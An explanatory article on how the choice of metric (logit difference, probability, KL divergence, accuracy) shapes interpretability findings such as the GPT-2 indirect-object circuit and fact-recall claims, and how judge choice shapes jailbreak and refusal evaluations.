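# How the choice of metric shapes what interpretability and safety evaluations find

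## Behaviours, metrics and mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Safety evaluation tests AI systems for conduct that developers or the public want to prevent, such as giving real help with a crime. In both fields, researchers have to decide early on how to turn the behaviour they want to study (the behaviour of interest) into a number (the metric). An interpretability researcher needs a metric to tell whether switching off part of a model made any difference, and an evaluator needs one to judge whether one model is safer than another. When the behaviour is hard to measure and researchers measure something easier in its place, the metric is a proxy.

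### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

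Suppose only three tokens could follow "The Eiffel Tower is in": "Paris" with a logit of 4, "Rome" with 2 and "the" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. "Paris" is about 7.4 times (e squared) as likely as "Rome" because its logit is 2 higher, regardless of the logit for "the".

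To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Paris" in the example rises to about 98 per cent, and close to zero the program always takes the top token. At ordinary settings, the choice of token is still partly random. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, uses 0.8 by default. A model can therefore refuse a request on one run and answer the same request on the next.

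The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how the vector then passes through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads mainly carry information from one position in the text to another, while the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total at the last position into logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

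A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given prompt. Components contribute by addition, so we can ask how much one of them contributed to a particular logit. This is much harder to ask of a whole response, which results from sampling hundreds of tokens in sequence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one specific token.

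### Activation patching

Activation patching is a standard way to test whether a component matters for an output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs on a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations of the components under study.
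2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Everything later in the model then computes from the transplanted value.

If the patched run produces "Paris", the transplanted activation probably carries something the answer depends on. The researcher repeats the patched run for every head or layer to map which ones matter.

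The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so a component that handles English, or landmarks in general, has much the same activation in both runs, and swapping that activation changes little. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the text if the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

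The direction of copying can also change the result. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original. If each of two heads can supply "Paris" on its own, corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring either one would bring it back.

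Patched runs also tend to produce outputs between the two original ones. For example, the probability of "Paris" might rise from 1 to 9 per cent while "Rome" remains the most likely answer. A researcher who counts only correct answers would record no effect, even though the probability of "Paris" rose ninefold.

### The indirect-object task

The usual test case for these methods is an unfinished prompt about two people: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of such prompts for GPT-2 small, using 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Researchers therefore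 have a plausible algorithm to look for inside the model, along with a correct token ("Mary") and an obvious wrong alternative ("John").

Even this behaviour can be measured in more than one way. A researcher can record how far the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John", or the probability of "Mary" among all tokens. The sentence could also continue with "the" or "his", so a component that makes names in general more likely raises the probability of "Mary" without favouring it over "John".

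Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the indirect-object task shows why the method matters. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the component's average output. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This erases what varies across the set, such as which name a head outputs, and keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name. Wang and colleagues used a reference set of sentences with three different, unrelated names. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another prompt, which amounts to patching a corrupted activation into a clean run.

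A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and run what remains. Faithfulness is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. (Some authors also require that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour.) Measuring faithfulness requires choosing a metric. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's average gap between the two names' logits with the full model's. A comparison over the entire vocabulary would be a stricter test of the same circuit, which would also have to match the model's probabilities for "the" and "his".

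A faithful circuit may be only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side but needs only one to do the task. Either circuit alone passes the faithfulness test, though the model uses both.

### Refusals, judges and attack success

Safety behaviours seldom have a single right token. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but a model can decline with an apology, a lecture, a change of subject or an answer too vague to be useful. A person or program therefore has to read each response and label it, and researchers call that person or program the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of automatic judge. A keyword judge searches for stock refusal phrases. A classifier is a model trained on human preferences or labels to give each response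 a risk score. A rubric judge is a general language model that follows written instructions, for example to rate how specific and how convincing the response is.

The refusal rate is the share of responses that the judge counts as refusals. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the jailbreak as successful. Many studies allow several attempts per request and count a success if any one attempt succeeds, so the rate depends on the number of attempts as well as on the judge. Changing only the judge can change how attacks rank. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested came first of eight under keyword matching and last under a rubric judge.

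Interpretability researchers also use refusal rate as a metric. They can add a pattern to a model's activations or remove one, count refusals before and after, and report the pattern as part of the mechanism of refusal.

### From behaviour to reported mechanism

Circuit studies follow a common routine, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* in order to automate part of it. Researchers notice a behaviour, collect prompts that bring it out and choose a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or single neurons. Then they patch repeatedly, discarding whatever does not matter. In one of their examples, GPT-2 small completes the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The metric is the total probability of the two-digit endings above 17 minus that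 of the rest.

| Step | Indirect-object study | Refusal study |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of interest | Working out who receives the object | Declining to help with harmful requests |
| Prompts | Template sentences with two names | Harmful requests, with harmless ones for comparison |
| Metric | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Share of responses with a refusal phrase |
| Intervention | Patch or ablate one head at a time | Remove a direction from the activations |
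| Report | A circuit of attention heads | A direction that controls refusal |

Researchers choose the metric before they look inside the model, and every later decision depends on it. Barez and colleagues define a component's importance as the metric on the normal run minus the metric on a run with that component's activation replaced. Automated searches permanently discard any connection whose removal changes the metric by less than a set threshold. A component that affects the behaviour but not the metric is therefore missing from the reported circuit. Checking the circuit's faithfulness with the same metric cannot reveal the omission.

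Safety evaluations have the same chain, except that they don't look inside the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into steps using measurement theory from the social sciences. Researchers must first define a loose concept such as safety precisely, here through criteria for which responses count as undesirable. They then need an instrument to measure it, here a set of prompts and a judge. Researchers want to know which responses are undesirable under the criteria, but they can only apply the judge, which is often a highly imperfect version of those criteria.

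Either step can go wrong. A precise definition can still measure the wrong thing, as Chouldechova and colleagues show with a hypothetical definition of an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly, but the result would not measure safety. A more realistic example is equating safety with refusing harmful prompts, which they find most jailbreak studies do.

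### Two kinds of error

Construct validity, a term from psychology and educational testing, is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmarks for language models need it too, since a benchmark is useful only as an estimate of some ability beyond itself. According to the National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report on school testing in the United States, the two main threats to construct validity are that a test misses important aspects of the concept or that it also measures things outside it.

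*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways an outcome measure can mislead in trials of AI tools. The measure may cover only the part of a job that the tool makes easier, or scores may rise because the tool makes people's work more fluent or wordier. Judges of jailbreaks also make two kinds of error: they count failed attacks as successes, and they miss real successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positives separately, because they directly inflate the attack success rate, and also reports recall, the share of real successes that a judge catches.

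A single metric can produce both false negatives and false positives. A refusal rate based on keyword matching misses refusals in which the model politely changes the subject, and it counts responses that open with "I'm sorry" but then supply everything the user asked for.

In a study of mechanisms, a metric that misses part of the behaviour leads to an incomplete explanation, because the components that produce the missing part never change the metric's value. If the metric responds to something else, the explanation can include components unrelated to the behaviour, such as the component in the indirect-object task that makes all names more likely.

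An intervention shows directly that changing a component changed a number. An explanation of that number also explains the behaviour only if the number tracks the behaviour, both when the model runs undisturbed and during the intervention. For example, counting apologies may be a fair measure of refusal in a model that writes normally. It is a poor measure if the intervention has reduced the model's output to gibberish, because gibberish contains no apologies and the measured refusal rate falls to zero.

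## What logit difference, probability, KL divergence and accuracy each register

Most studies of next-token behaviour use one of five metrics: logit difference, log probability, probability, KL divergence or top-1 accuracy. All five are calculated from the same logits, but they respond differently when an intervention shifts those logits. With a little calculus, we can predict which components a study could find with each metric and which it would miss.

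### Formulas and gradients

In this section, z is the list of logits at the last position of the prompt, and p is the list of probabilities that softmax computes from them. The subscript r marks the right token ("Mary" in the indirect-object task), and w marks the wrong token chosen for comparison ("John").

Of the five metrics, only KL divergence needs two runs. It compares the clean run's probabilities p with the patched run's probabilities q across the whole vocabulary, and is zero only if they match exactly. The gradient of a metric gives how fast the metric changes as each logit rises. In the table, e_r is the vector with a 1 in the right token's place and 0 everywhere else, and e_w is the same for the wrong token.

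| Metric | Formula | Gradient with respect to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z_r − z_w | e_r − e_w |
| Log probability | log p_r = z_r − log(sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j) | e_r − p |
| Probability | p_r = exp(z_r) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j) | p_r(e_r − p) |
| KL divergence from the clean run | sum of p_j log(p_j / q_j) over all tokens j | q − p |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 if z_r is the highest logit, otherwise 0 | 0, except where two tokens tie for first |

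The gradient of logit difference with respect to the logits is constant, so adding 0.1 to the logit of "Mary" raises the logit difference by 0.1 whether the model gave "Mary" a probability near 1 or almost no probability.

The first term of the formula contributes e_r to the gradient of log probability. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j. Raising the right token's logit by a small amount therefore raises the log probability by (1 − p_r) times that amount, and raising any other token's logit z_j lowers it by p_j times that amount. By the chain rule, the gradient of probability is p_r times the gradient of log p_r.

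The clean run's distribution p is fixed, so an intervention changes KL divergence only through q, in the term −Σ p_j log q_j. The gradient of this term with respect to the logits is q − p, which is zero before any intervention because q equals p. KL divergence is at its minimum there, so a small change in the logits barely moves it. For small changes, KL is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. An intervention one tenth the size therefore produces a KL about one hundredth the size.

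Researchers usually report how much a patch changes the metric. Zhang and Nanda subtract the corrupted run's value from the patched run's. For logit difference, they also divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For KL divergence, the effect of a patch is how much closer it brings the output to the clean run's.

### A worked example

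Suppose the clean run on the store prompt gives logits of 2 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for "the", and that all other tokens have negligible probability. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A researcher intervenes on three components, one at a time. Intervening on A adds 1 to the logit for "Mary", intervening on B adds 1 to the logits for both names, and intervening on C subtracts 1 from the logit for "John".

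| Intervention | Logit difference | Log probability of "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | KL from the clean run | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Mary" +1 | +1 | +0.24 | +0.18 | 0.097 | no change |
| B: both names +1 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.04 | 0.031 | no change |
| C: "John" −1 | +1 | +0.17 | +0.12 | 0.077 | no change |

A researcher using logit difference would report A and C as equally important and miss B. With probability or log probability, A comes first, C second and B a distant third. KL gives the same order but has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an intervention helped or hurt. Subtracting 1 from the "Mary" logit would also give a positive KL, 0.120. A researcher using accuracy would report no effect, because "Mary" is the top token throughout.

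Whether logit difference should detect B depends on the research question. B is a distraction when studying how the model identifies who receives the milk, and Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly because it screens out heads like B that boost every name. But B is relevant to why the model continues with a name instead of "the", and a researcher studying that question would miss it by using logit difference.

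The tie between A and C also hides the fact that A promotes the right answer while C suppresses a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda think these two operations probably have different mechanisms. Researchers can tell them apart by looking at each logit separately.

The changes in probability also depend on the logit of "the", a token unrelated to either name. If "the" had started with a logit of 4 instead of 0, it would have been the most likely token, and the same three interventions would have raised the probability of "Mary" by about 0.15, 0.13 and 0.003. B would look almost as important as A, and C would seem to have almost no effect, because most of the probability taken from "John" would go to "the". The changes in logit difference would still be +1, 0 and +1.

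### Saturation and thresholds

The probability of the right token, p_r, is most sensitive to that token's logit when it is near one half. The derivative is p_r(1 − p_r), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and close to zero at both ends. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, 50 per cent to 88 per cent, and 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent. A component that adds 2 to the logit in all three cases would therefore look decisive in the second and negligible in the other two if its effect were measured by probability.

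The flattening of probability near 1 is called saturation. Log probability saturates there too, because its slope with respect to the logit, 1 − p_r, goes to zero as p_r approaches 1. But when p_r is near 0, log probability changes almost one for one with the logit.

Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference coincides with a jump in the probability of the answer. In later layers, the probability and log probability level off. Much of the sharpness in the probability plot comes from softmax, but a reader who saw only that plot would conclude that the computation happens in a narrow band of layers.

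Accuracy has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose "John" leads "Mary" by 3.5 in the corrupted run, and restoring each of four heads reduces that lead by 1. Restoring any one head leaves "John" on top, so accuracy shows no effect. If the researcher restores them one after another, the answer changes only at the fourth head, which then appears responsible for the whole effect. If "John" had led by only 0.5, each head would have looked sufficient on its own. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the rank of the correct answer changes only near layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competitors, so rank doesn't show any of the other changes.

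For these reasons, Heimersheim and Nanda advise against discrete metrics during exploration, when a researcher needs to give partial credit. They think accuracy suits a later stage, when the researcher has a complete circuit and wants to know whether it gets the answer right.

### Harmful components and damaged models

Some components make the right answer less likely. Whether a researcher can find them using probability as the metric depends on which prompt the experiment starts from. In a patched run that starts from the corrupted prompt, the effect is the new probability of "Mary" minus the old one. A probability can't go below zero, so patching can lower it by at most its old value.

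If "Mary" starts at a probability of 1 per cent, a component that lowers its logit by 2 reduces that probability to about 0.14 per cent, a loss of less than one percentage point. A component that raises its logit by 2 increases the probability to about 7 per cent, a gain of six points. Logit difference would show the two effects as equally strong, at −2 and +2. On a map of probability effects, the helpful component would stand out and the harmful one would be indistinguishable from noise. This is why Zhang and Nanda missed a known harmful head in GPT-2 small when they used probability.

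Probability can also hide a component's harmful effect when it is already close to 100 per cent. If the clean run gives "Mary" 99 per cent, removing a harmful component can add at most one percentage point. Log probability can fall without limit, so it shows harm in a corrupted run, but it also has little room to rise near certainty.

Logit difference has no floor or ceiling, but it can produce a false positive that probability avoids. In the corrupted run, the model usually prefers the wrong name. Suppose the logit difference is −3 in that run and +3 in the clean run. If a patch breaks the model so that every token gets the same logit, the logit difference becomes 0. After Zhang and Nanda's normalisation, the patch scores 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behaviour. A patch that only halved every logit would score 0.25.

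Other metrics would show the damage. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the broken model gives "Mary" a probability of about 0.002 per cent. The KL divergence from a confident clean run would be roughly 10, a hundred times the value for component A. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this failure and suggest checking the log probabilities of the individual answers whenever logit difference improves.

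### Estimating thousands of patches at once

The gradients also matter because researchers use them to avoid running most patches. In circuit work, an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and activation patching needs a separate run for each edge and each pair of prompts.

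Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect from one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, define it, the score of an edge is

(corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, at the clean run.

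This is a first-order Taylor estimate, which assumes the metric keeps the slope it has at the clean run. If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of activation, and corrupting the edge would lower the activation by 0.5, the estimated effect is −1. Real activations are lists of numbers, so the program multiplies the change in each entry by the metric's slope for that entry and adds up the products. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

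EAP fails with KL divergence because it gives every edge a score of zero, however much the edge matters. The gradient with respect to an activation is the gradient with respect to the logits, q − p, multiplied by the derivative of the logits with respect to that activation, and q − p is zero at the clean run. In the worked example, EAP would estimate 0 for A, B and C, whose true values are 0.097, 0.031 and 0.077. Syed and colleagues used logit difference and other task-specific metrics instead.

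Those metrics can have a milder version of the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses EAP with the log probability of the correct answer, notes that the estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero at the clean run. The gradient of log probability with respect to the logits, e_r − p, is close to zero whenever the model is nearly sure of the right token, and researchers look for that confidence when they choose a behaviour to study.

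Logit difference has a constant gradient with respect to the logits, but the logits depend nonlinearly on activations deep in the network, so a linear estimate of a patching effect can still be poor. Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching (EAP) scores with real patching effects on a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. Even so, EAP recovered previously published circuits better than the slower automated search on two of three tasks, so a rough score can still rank the most important edges near the top.

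Hanna and colleagues deal with flat gradients by measuring the slope at several places. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), works as follows:

1. Take the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token) of the clean and corrupted prompts, and blend them in fixed proportions.
2. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of the metric.
3. Average these gradients and multiply by the difference between the edge's corrupted and clean activations.

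The five blends lie 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The last is the clean prompt, where the gradient of KL is still zero. At the other four, the model's output differs from the clean output, so q − p is not zero.

A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose KL is the square of the distance from the clean prompt, with the fully corrupted prompt at distance 1. The slope is then twice the distance. It is 0 at the clean prompt, so plain EAP estimates an effect of 0. At the five blends the slopes are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.8. This is below the true effect of 1 but usable, and more blends would improve it.

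In a real model, the blends corrupt the whole prompt at once, whereas a patch corrupts one edge in an otherwise clean run, so EAP-IG is not simply a more precise version of EAP's estimate. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Its errors, compared with real patching, were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with the real effects (above 0.8 on every task), and it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they included 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this failure.

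On the indirect-object task, both gradient methods found much less faithful circuits than real patching did with logit difference, but the gap disappeared with KL divergence. On another task, naming the category a thing belongs to, EAP-IG with KL reached full faithfulness, but circuits built from real patching scores did not. Hanna and colleagues treat that result with caution, because a circuit can score well by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

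A straight path between two prompts can also pass through regions where gradients are near zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found this over roughly the first and last fifths of the path for one edge of the indirect-object circuit, so only the middle contributed much. They replace the straight path with one that follows the model's gradients, and report circuits up to 17.7 per cent more faithful.

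Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, still call EAP-IG the state of the art but object that it weights every step equally, even though an activation may barely move in one step and jump in the next. Their version weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. The circuits it found for different samples of prompts from the same dataset overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

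Researchers can also skip the gradients and patch edges one at a time, measuring each effect with KL, as the original automated search does. But the flatness of KL then makes rounding errors a problem. Most edges matter little, and a small effect on the logits produces a far smaller KL. The computer calculates that KL by subtracting larger numbers that nearly cancel, so the rounding errors can be larger than the KL itself.

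Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, compared edge scores from a standard circuit-finding library with higher-precision values. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, or more than 10 per cent off. At the default 32-bit precision, 19 per cent of scores were wrong for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 46 per cent for a task about completing years, and 59 per cent for the indirect-object task in the larger GPT-2 medium. Thousands of scores were negative.

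The errors changed the circuits less than you would expect from these figures. They affected scores below about one millionth, which changed which minor edges passed a low threshold, but the 1,000 highest-scoring edges stayed the same in all three cases. But at 16-bit precision, which researchers use to save memory, only 38 per cent of the top 1,000 edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. Yang and colleagues removed nearly all of the errors by computing KL directly from the logits with a rearranged formula.

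### The case for each metric

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree. Their main argument is that this metric matches how the model is built. The residual stream is a running sum, so each component contributes a fixed amount to the logit difference, apart from a rescaling step just before the logits. Researchers can measure these amounts and add them up.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. It adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt, but its effect on probability depends on the rest of the model. They present the argument for logit difference as something that works well in practice rather than as a rule, and it is weaker for components that adjust their output according to how strongly the model already favours an answer.

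Logit difference also requires the researcher to name a right and a wrong token, and many behaviours have no obvious pair. KL divergence needs no labels, so it works for any next-token task, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues recommend it for automated searches.

Their other reason is that logit difference has no natural maximum. A candidate circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model, for instance because it leaves out heads that favour "John". In one modified version of their search, the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, while the published indirect-object circuit has 3.55. If the aim is to match the model, a candidate that overshoots gets closer to the target by losing useful components, so the search discards parts it would otherwise have kept. The result then depends on the order in which the search visits the components.

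The target for KL is always zero, and any departure from the clean output makes it positive. Suppose a circuit omits one head that adds 1 to the logit for "Mary" and another that adds 1 to the logit for "John". In the worked example, the logit difference stays at 1, so the circuit looks complete. The KL is 0.054, because both names have become less likely relative to "the". Averaging over prompts can also hide errors in the logit difference. A circuit whose logit difference is too high on one prompt and too low on the next can still match the model's average. These errors can't cancel in the average KL, because KL is never negative.

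Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried. It worked fairly well on every task except the Python documentation task, where the task's own metric did better.

The drawback is that KL counts every change in the output distribution, including changes the researcher isn't studying. In the worked example, component B has a KL of 0.031 even though it doesn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". With a real vocabulary, a patch might shift probability from "the" to "his", and a search using KL could include the responsible edge in the indirect-object circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore reserve KL for studies of the model's full output. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a task must also account for the full output.

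A compromise is to measure KL from both reference runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering vectors for refusal, notes that plain KL can make an edge look important when patching it moves the output away from both the clean and corrupted runs. Its alternative takes the difference between the patched output's KL divergences from the two runs, so it registers only movement between them. The new metric performed much like logit difference, which remained the study's main measure.

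Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) plot both logits and probabilities in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions. Logits show when a component demotes an answer, a change that can be too small to see after softmax if the answer's probability is near zero. Probabilities show whether an answer is competitive with the rest of the vocabulary, and they can be compared between models whose logits are on different scales.

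Metrics can also measure something inside the model. Heimersheim and Nanda mention the attention that a particular head pays to the indirect object, which can help trace what controls that head. *Weight Patching* (2026) scores interventions by how close they bring an internal vector to a reference vector, then repeats the analysis with KL. On an instruction-following task in Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of heatmaps highlighted the same heads and neurons. The paper compared them by eye and on only one task, but because the two metrics measure very different things, their agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of either one.

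## Published circuits re-examined with a different metric

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups retested published circuits, or published claims about where a model does something, using a different metric on the same model and task. Most of this work used GPT-2 small, and the largest model has six billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that size, a researcher can patch every head under several metrics in a reasonable time.

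### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes the store prompt with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which are central. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

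Two heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11), work against the right answer by lowering the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which avoids a high training loss when it is wrong. Eight backup name mover heads take over if the regular name movers fail. Removing all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

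The circuit is known for recovering 87 per cent of the model's performance. The full model has an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit falls short by 0.46, or 13 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so it recovered about 97 per cent of the performance by the same calculation. By this metric alone, the simpler circuit is better, although it leaves out heads that affect the output.

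Wang and colleagues showed that a simpler circuit was incomplete by removing whole classes of heads from both that circuit and the full model. The full model's performance dropped much less. The published circuit did well on that test but failed a harsher one. In that test, they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would open the widest gap between the circuit and the full model. The gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference.

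Even the full model's success at the task depends on the metric. The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on 99.3 per cent of prompts, but the average probability of "Mary" is only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of that paper's prompts right. A stricter definition of a right answer, such as requiring "Mary" to beat every other token, could explain much of the gap between 79.7 and 99.3 per cent, and different prompts could also contribute.

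### Where a model recalls facts

Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in"). They had corrupted prompts with random noise and measured the probability of the right answer.

Zhang and Nanda tested the claim on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted each prompt's subject in two ways. Token replacement swaps it for a similar subject, such as the Colosseum. Noise corruption adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each position in the prompt.

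The table gives the total effect at the last subject token, summed over all layers, divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement and probability, the last subject token has more than four times the effect of the middle ones, which seems to strongly support the 2022 claim. With logit difference, its lead shrinks to 22 per cent, and under noise the middle tokens have the larger total effect. The last token matters by either metric, but it stands out clearly from the rest of the subject only when the metric is probability. Zhang and Nanda found the same pattern when they restored fewer or more layers at a time, and in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

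Softmax is a likely reason, because it gives extra weight to patches that already make the answer competitive.

The corruption method also affects the ratio. Switching from probability to logit difference divides the ratio by about 3.5 under token replacement and 2.3 under noise. Switching from token replacement to noise divides it by about 2.5 when measured by probability and 1.6 by logit difference. A 4.33 from one paper and a 0.77 from another would differ in both metric and corruption method.

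In other experiments, the corruption method changed the results with either metric. When Zhang and Nanda patched only the last subject token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak almost disappeared under token replacement. The highest effect under noise was two to five times the highest under token replacement.

Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, token replacement concentrated the effects up to four times more strongly than noise did, and on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result. Restoring several layers together also exaggerates peaks. In GPT-2 XL, this had 1.4 to 1.75 times the total effect of restoring the same layers one by one.

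In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak across layers that Stolfo and colleagues had found, and traced it mainly to a division in the metric. Stolfo and colleagues had measured relative changes in probability, including the rise in the right answer's probability divided by its value in the corrupted run. By this measure, a rise from 0.1 to 2 per cent counts as 19, while a rise from 20 to 40 per cent counts as 1. Replacing tokens usually leaves the right answer with a tiny probability, so the division magnifies modest differences between layers.

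### A harmful head hidden by the floor

Zhang and Nanda also checked which heads of the indirect-object circuit they could find with simple activation patching. For token replacement, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They restored one head at a time and averaged the effect over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average for all heads.

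| Corruption and metric | Name movers (of 3) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement, probability | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Token replacement, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

(Induction heads give the S-inhibition heads a second signal that a name has been repeated.)

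Under token replacement, the metric changes only one entry. Probability misses the negative name mover 11.10, and logit difference finds it.

The cause is that probability cannot fall below zero. "Mary" averages only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. The average effect across heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the lower cut-off at −0.027. A harmful head meets the cut-off only if patching it reduces the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to below 0.003. Head 11.10 missed it with an effect of −0.022, although it removed nearly three quarters of the available probability.

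The upper cut-off is 0.033, so a helpful head only has to raise the probability from 0.03 to 0.063. If we treat the averages as a single prompt and hold the other logits fixed, the logit for "Mary" has to rise by about 0.8. For a harmful head it has to fall by about 2.3, almost three times as much, even though the threshold is symmetric in probability.

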